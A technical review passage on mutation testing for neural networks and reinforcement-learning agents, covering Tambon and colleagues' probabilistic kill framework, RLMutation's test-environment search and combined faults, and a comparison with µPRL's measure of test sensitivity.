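Three members of the team, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, had already measured false alarms for supervised networks in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They trained 200 healthy models to recognise handwritten digits, and another 200 for each of five faults that removed between 3% and 31% of the training data. They split the healthy models into two sets of 100 and treated one set as unknown. They then drew 20 models from each set, applied DeepCrime's p-value and effect-size conditions, and repeated this many times with different draws and splits. They compared healthy models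 with mutants in the same way for each fault.

| Training data removed | Share of comparisons that declared a mutant |
|---|---|
| None (healthy) | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% for healthy models is about what we should expect, since a p-value threshold of 0.05 allows false alarms about 5% of the time. The middle rows are more troubling, because two testers who removed 9% of the data and trained their own 20 models could easily reach opposite verdicts. The test can even kill a mutant with a smaller fault and miss one with a larger fault. Using the models supplied with DeepCrime, it killed the mutant with 9.29% of the data removed but not the one with 12.38% removed.

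Their remedy was to estimate the probability of a kill instead of giving a single verdict. The tester draws 20 healthy and 20 mutant models from larger pools 100 times and counts the kills, k. If all kill probabilities are treated as equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(1 + k, 101 − k) distribution for the kill probability. With 45 kills, for example, the distribution centres on about 0.45. To allow for the limited size of the pools, the tester resamples the models 100 times, repeats the estimate on each resample, and averages the distributions.

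To decide whether a mutant is killed, the method measures the averaged distribution's Hellinger distance from the distribution for a mutant that the test never kills, and divides this by its distance from the distribution for one that the test always kills. A ratio above 1 favours a kill, a ratio below 1 favours survival, and a ratio near 1 supports neither. In the digit example, the faults that removed 9.29% and 12.38% of the data both had a ratio of 1.00, so their results no longer contradict each other.

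Tambon and colleagues cautiously suggested accepting a kill only at 1.15 or above, and at that threshold only the largest fault was killed. They based the scale partly on their own results and acknowledged that its intermediate levels may seem arbitrary. The estimated probability is probably more useful than its label.

The main obstacle is the number of models that must be trained. The method used 200 for each version of a program, and its estimates became less reliable with fewer. Errors tended to be largest for medium-sized faults, where a more stable verdict would help most.

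RLMutation didn't adopt this approach. Tambon and colleagues say they did not account for the effect of which agents happened to be trained, and that it would be interesting to check whether the same problem exists in reinforcement learning. Training 200 agents for every healthy and mutant configuration would have taken about 14,800 runs, ten times as many as the original design. Training 200 healthy agents for each of the six combinations of environment and algorithm would have taken 1,200 runs, fewer than the original design, and would have given a false-alarm rate for all three rules.

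### Later uses of repeated runs

In *Software Testing of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a student dissertation at Trinity College Dublin, Popoola (2024) extended RLMutation to continuous actions. In the continuous version of CartPole, the agent chooses any value between −1 and 1 instead of left or right. The experiment covered PPO, A2C and DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an algorithm designed for continuous actions. Each group had 10 agents, and AVG required 70% of the ratios to fall below the threshold. R killed 24 of the 36 mutants (67%), and AVG killed 21, which the dissertation reports as an average of 59%. The two rules agreed on most mutants.

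The result agrees in direction with the original study, but the evidence is weak. Popoola states that all the agents had seed 0. Agents trained under identical conditions with the same seed should be nearly identical, so comparing them would reveal little about how training varies. Some pairs did give different results, so either the description is incomplete or there was another source of randomness. Popoola also confuses the p-value with power when explaining R.

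One of its mutants replaced the optimizer with Adam, which Popoola says all three algorithms already used by default. If so, the mutant changed nothing, and any kill was a false alarm. R killed it in one of the three cases, which Popoola attributes to a discrepancy in the statistical test. However, Stable-Baselines3 normally uses RMSprop for A2C, so killing the A2C mutant would have been legitimate.

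Agents built on large language models can also act differently each time they run, even without retraining. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes mutation operators that alter the agent's prompt, tools, model or context, and bases test verdicts on repeated runs. It counts an altered agent as worse if its probability of success falls by more than a chosen margin. When there are too few runs to tell, the verdict is "inconclusive". RLMutation's published results instead combine inconclusive cases with mutants that survived, so a reader can't tell a harmless fault from one that needed more agents to detect.

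Repeated runs are expensive here too. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. At $5 to $15 a run, a single check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, reduced the number of runs by 78% in the AgentAssay experiments.

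## Test environments, combined faults and the measurement of test quality

The original environment is only one test. To compare different tests, Tambon and colleagues generated more by changing two physical parameters of each simulation. They then used the results to choose which faults to combine.

### Searching for test environments

A test environment almost identical to the original would probably produce the same test results, so it would add little. If the pole were extremely heavy, every agent would fail, healthy or not. The team therefore looked for the point at which healthy agents' rewards start to differ from those in the original environment.

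| Environment | Parameter | Original value | Search limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Mass of the cart | 1.0 | 1.0 to 20 |
| CartPole | Mass of the pole | 0.1 | 0.1 to 20 |
| LunarLander | Gravity | −10 | −20 to 0 |
| LunarLander | Side engine power | 0.6 | 0 to 5 |

The search first changes one parameter at a time, starting at its limit. If the healthy agents' rewards there don't differ from the original ones, the limit itself becomes a test environment. Otherwise a binary search halves the interval until it is narrow enough. The kill rule in use, R or DtR, decides whether the rewards differ. A search on the cart's mass might go like this, with invented results:

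| Cart mass tried | Healthy agents' rewards | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | differ | 1 to 20 |
| 10.5 | no detectable difference | 10.5 to 20 |
| 15.25 | differ | 10.5 to 15.25 |
| 12.875 | no detectable difference | 12.875 to 15.25 |

After a few more steps, the search might settle on a mass of 13, close to the heaviest cart the healthy agents can handle normally.

The next stage tests points between the environments already found. Suppose the search on the pole's mass ended at 6. The midpoint between an environment with a cart of mass 13 and the normal pole, and one with the normal cart and a pole of mass 6, has a cart of mass 7 and a pole of mass 3.05. If the healthy agents' rewards don't differ there, this environment joins the set. If they do, another binary search runs from that point back towards the original environment.

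CartPole's original masses are also its lower limits, so the search can only increase them. This gives four environments: the original, two with one changed mass each, and one between those two. LunarLander's parameters can increase or decrease, which gives up to nine environments.

Searching with healthy agents alone saves computation, because the same 20 agents serve for every mutant. It also makes kills easier to interpret, since the healthy agents can still cope. But this standard is loose when healthy agents vary a lot. R detects only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. DQN agents on CartPole have a standard deviation of 143, so they could lose almost 130 points on average without R detecting a change.

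Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that the search also assumes behaviour changes fairly smoothly with the parameters. If healthy agents did well at a limit but badly halfway there, the search would accept the limit without detecting the problem.

### How many environments killed each mutant

Tambon and colleagues write that all the test environments killed five mutants, but they list six, the same ones that every kill rule caught in the original environment. The table below gives the counts for the other six mutants, with R first and DtR second in each cell.

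| Mutant | CartPole PPO | CartPole A2C | CartPole DQN | LunarLander PPO | LunarLander A2C | LunarLander DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments tried | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 6 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 |
| Repeat | 0, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 8, 9 |
| Reward Noise | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| No Discount Factor | 4, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 6 | 6, 7 | 9, 9 |
| Missing Terminal State | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 |
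| ReLU activation | 3, 4 | 4, 4 | – | 4, 3 | 3, 7 | – |
| Sigmoid activation | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 6 | 5, 6 | 0, 4 |

For PPO on LunarLander under DtR, the published row gives some counts out of 8 and others out of 6. The correct number of test environments is almost certainly 6, because with 8, several of the "always killed" mutants would have survived in two of them, and the team would have had more faults to combine than it did.

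Under R, testing only in the original environment, where the agents trained, killed 49 of the 68 mutants. Adding the new environments killed nine more, for a total of 58. Checking more environments also creates more chances for a false alarm, but R's false alarm rate should be below 1% per environment, so false alarms probably explain few of the nine.

Most mutants still don't help identify which environments are better tests. Under R, 45 mutants were killed in every environment and 10 in none, which leaves 13 that distinguish one environment from another. Under DtR, 15 do. Every mutant was killed in at least two environments under DtR, so the full sets of environments already have a mutation score of 100%.

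The counts are another reason to be cautious about DtR. In the team's earlier results, the original CartPole environment did not kill the Reward Noise mutant of PPO under DtR. Here all four environments killed it, although the original should be one of the four. DtR samples agents at random, so a borderline mutant may get a different result if the test is rerun.

Tambon and colleagues suggest that faults are harder to detect in more complex environments. Under R, 86% of the individual checks on CartPole killed the mutant, compared with 68% on LunarLander. Two environments are too few to establish a trend, especially when their healthy agents vary by such different amounts. Under R, the mutant with a missing terminal state was killed in 10 of 12 checks on CartPole but only 2 of 26 on LunarLander, although the team describes CartPole agents as less affected by this fault.

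Which environments kill a mutant can be more informative than how many do. The original LunarLander environment did not kill the PPO mutant with the ReLU activation function, but under R, four of the eight environments did. Environments with weaker gravity than the original killed it, but those with stronger gravity didn't. When gravity was close to its original value, the environment killed the mutant only if it also had a more powerful side engine.

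Tambon and colleagues see this as the start of a fault-detection method that uses the conditions under which an agent fails as clues to the fault. They show that a straight line can separate the four environments that killed the mutant from the four that didn't. This is suggestive, but a line could separate eight random verdicts up to 23% of the time, and the team chose this example from many.

### Combining two faults

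Tambon and colleagues took their definitions for combined faults from work by Yue Jia and Mark Harman on ordinary programs. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill fault A, and environments 2, 3 and 4 kill fault B. Four environments therefore kill at least one of the two. A program with both faults is a second-order mutant, and its type depends on which environments kill it:

| Environments that kill the pair | Type | Reason |
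|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | Not subsuming | As many environments kill the pair as kill at least one part |
| {1, 2, 3} | Weakly subsuming, coupled | Fewer than four kill the pair, and some of them also kill a part |
| {2} | Strongly subsuming, coupled | The only environment that kills the pair also kills both parts |
| {5} | Weakly subsuming, decoupled | Fewer than four kill the pair, and none of them kills either part |

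The team combined only non-trivial faults, those that some but not all of the environments had killed. Four faults qualified for A2C on LunarLander under R: No Discount Factor, Missing Terminal State, ReLU and sigmoid. Four faults make six pairs, but the results contain only five. The missing pair is presumably ReLU with sigmoid, because both replace the same activation function. The same exclusion explains why six faults gave 14 pairs instead of 15 under DtR.

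For each pair of faults, the team trained new agents with both and ran them in the existing test environments. Configurations with fewer than two non-trivial faults had no pairs.

| Kill rule | Configuration | Non-trivial faults | Pairs | Not subsuming | Weakly subsuming | Strongly subsuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | CartPole PPO | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | CartPole A2C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
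| R | LunarLander PPO | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | LunarLander A2C | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| R | Total | | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| DtR | LunarLander PPO | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| DtR | LunarLander A2C | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| DtR | LunarLander DQN | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DtR | Total | | 23 | 7 | 16 | 0 |

The two totals overlap because all six of R's LunarLander pairs also appear under DtR. There are 29 distinct pairs, which implies another 580 training runs at 20 agents per pair.

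### Are the combinations harder to kill?

Tambon and colleagues conclude that most of the combined mutants are subsuming and therefore harder to kill than their parts. That majority is due to the results under DtR, where 16 of 23 are subsuming, since only half are under R (6 of 12).

Inferring that a pair of faults is harder to kill because it is "subsuming" is a bigger problem. Suppose environments 1 and 2 kill one fault, environments 3 and 4 kill the other, and environments 1, 2 and 3 kill the pair. The pair is subsuming because three environments kill it, while four kill at least one of the single faults. But only two environments kill each fault alone, so the pair is easier to kill than either fault.

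A pair can be subsuming even when its faults don't interact. If the pair in this example behaved exactly like the first fault, environments 1 and 2 would kill it, and it would still count as subsuming. Showing that a combination is harder to detect would require comparing the number of environments that kill it with the number that kill each fault separately. The published totals don't include that comparison, so the 20 weakly subsuming results don't establish whether combined faults are harder to detect.

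The two strongly subsuming pairs are better evidence. Both came from PPO on CartPole, where the non-trivial faults were Reward Noise, Missing Terminal State and the ReLU activation. Three of the four environments killed each fault and the original environment killed none, so each of the three modified environments must have killed all three faults. At most two of these environments killed each strongly subsuming pair, so for each pair at least one environment killed both faults separately but did not kill their combination. The team was looking for this kind of exception to the coupling hypothesis.

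It is a small exception, though. The difference may come down to a single environment, and each verdict rests on one group of 20 newly trained agents, so another group might have given a different result. Jia and Harman found that strongly subsuming mutants are also rare in ordinary software, making up less than 1% of subsuming mutants.

### How µPRL measures test quality

RLMutation counts how many environments kill a mutant. *µPRL* instead checks whether a demanding set of tests scores higher against its mutants than an easy set does. Its tests vary the conditions at the start of an episode, while RLMutation's search changes the physics of the simulation.

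The µPRL team trained 10 original agents and 10 mutant agents for each setting, and paired each original with a mutant trained on the same sequence of starting conditions. It then counted each agent's successes and failures in the tests, and compared the two failure rates in each pair with Fisher's exact test. A mutant agent counted as killed if the p-value was below 0.05.

For example, if the original agent fails 2 of 50 tests and the mutant fails 10, the p-value is about 0.03 and the pair counts as a kill. If the mutant fails only 7, the p-value is about 0.16 and the mutant survives. The killing rate excludes pairs in which the original fails more often than the mutant. It is the share of the remaining pairs that count as kills, and the mutant is considered killed overall if the rate is at least 50%.

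Dropping those pairs stops the tool from counting an improvement as a detected fault, which can happen with R. But it can also cause random variation to count as a kill. Suppose a fault has no effect, but training is so erratic that any two agents differ significantly. The mutant is better in about half the pairs, which are dropped. The original is significantly better in every remaining pair, so the killing rate is 100%. Few agents are that erratic, but DQN agents on CartPole may come close enough for this to matter.

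As a check, the team recalculated about 1,700 verdicts with bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. The new verdicts matched those from Fisher's test 88% of the time. In 65% of the disagreements, the mutant counted as killed only under Fisher's test.

Before scoring any tests, µPRL replays the starting conditions from training and discards any mutant they don't kill, because it is probably equivalent to the original program. It also discards as trivial any mutant that fails, on average, in more than 90% of the training episodes in which the original succeeds. The team sampled five values for each changed setting and kept the one closest to normal that passed both checks. For example, if discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.45 all passed, they would keep 0.9.

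To build the weak test set, the team ran the original agent from 200 random starting conditions and kept the 50 in which it stayed furthest from failure. In CartPole, this meant the cart stayed well away from the edge and the pole stayed close to upright. For the strong set, the team trained a neural network for each mutant to predict failures. The team then chose 100 starting conditions, each with the highest predicted chance of failure among 500 random candidates.

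A mutation operator's score for a test set is the average killing rate of its mutants. If S is the score of the strong set and W is the score of the weak set, then

sensitivity = (S − W) ÷ S

and the sensitivity is 0 if the weak set scores higher. A value near 1 means that the strong tests kill mutants that the weak tests almost always miss. Because it is a ratio, it can be high even when both sets do poorly. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, one algorithm's mutants had a perfect sensitivity of 1.0 with average scores of just 0.17 for the strong tests and 0 for the weak ones.

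### µPRL and RLMutation compared

The µPRL team ran both test sets on RLMutation's published mutants for the four configurations that the tools share:

| Configuration | µPRL: weak, strong | µPRL sensitivity | RLMutation: weak, strong | RLMutation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole DQN | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0 |
| CartPole PPO | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0 |
| LunarLander PPO | 0.08, 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.04 |
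| LunarLander DQN | 0.31, 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.00, 0.82 | 0 |

µPRL's sensitivity was higher every time, especially on LunarLander. In two further environments, Humanoid and a parking task, it ranged from 0.50 to 1.0. Its figures are averages over operators, so they don't exactly match the formula applied to the average scores. RLMutation's 0.04 is harder to explain, because equal scores should give 0 and rounding can't account for the gap.

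µPRL's sensitivities for the four shared configurations are based on just 16 mutants, with one selected setting per operator. Only two of these mutants are for PPO on CartPole.

µPRL removed its trivial mutants, but RLMutation's seem to have stayed in. The RLMutation scores on CartPole match 9 out of 10 mutants for DQN and 11 out of 12 for PPO, which are the full numbers of mutants for those configurations. Easy mutants dilute sensitivity. If six of twelve mutants always die, and the weak tests kill three of the others while the strong tests kill all six, the sensitivity is 0.25. Without the easy mutants it would be 0.5. But this can't explain the zeros on CartPole. Where the two test sets have equal scores, removing mutants that both of them kill leaves the scores equal.

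A more serious complication is that each tool kept its own kill rules. The strong set has twice as many tests as the weak one, which alone makes µPRL's rule more likely to detect a difference. If the original fails 4% of the time and the mutant 14%, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.16 with 50 tests and 0.02 with 100, so only the larger set kills the mutant, even though its tests are no harder. RLMutation's rules compare groups of agents, so extra episodes help them much less. µPRL also uses a killing rate, which can reflect a change in one pair, while RLMutation gives each mutant a single verdict.

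The strong tests may also have favoured µPRL's mutants. The team trained a failure predictor for each µPRL mutant, but doesn't describe training any for RLMutation's mutants. If the team reused the existing tests, it evaluated RLMutation's mutants with tests designed to expose other faults.

The comparison shows that RLMutation's mutants, judged by its own kill rules, barely distinguish easy starting conditions from difficult ones. This fits the team's finding that most of the mutants are killed in every environment. The comparison doesn't show whether the operators or the kill rules are responsible. Applying each tool's kill rule to the other's mutants would help to answer that, with little new training because the agents are public.

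Milder faults would probably help, and RLMutation could produce them by applying its environment-level operators at 5% or 20% of steps instead of every step. Similarly, µPRL can change a setting by a small or large amount, and Li and colleagues propose assessing the quality of test sets with DRLMutation's operators, which disrupt agents to varying degrees.
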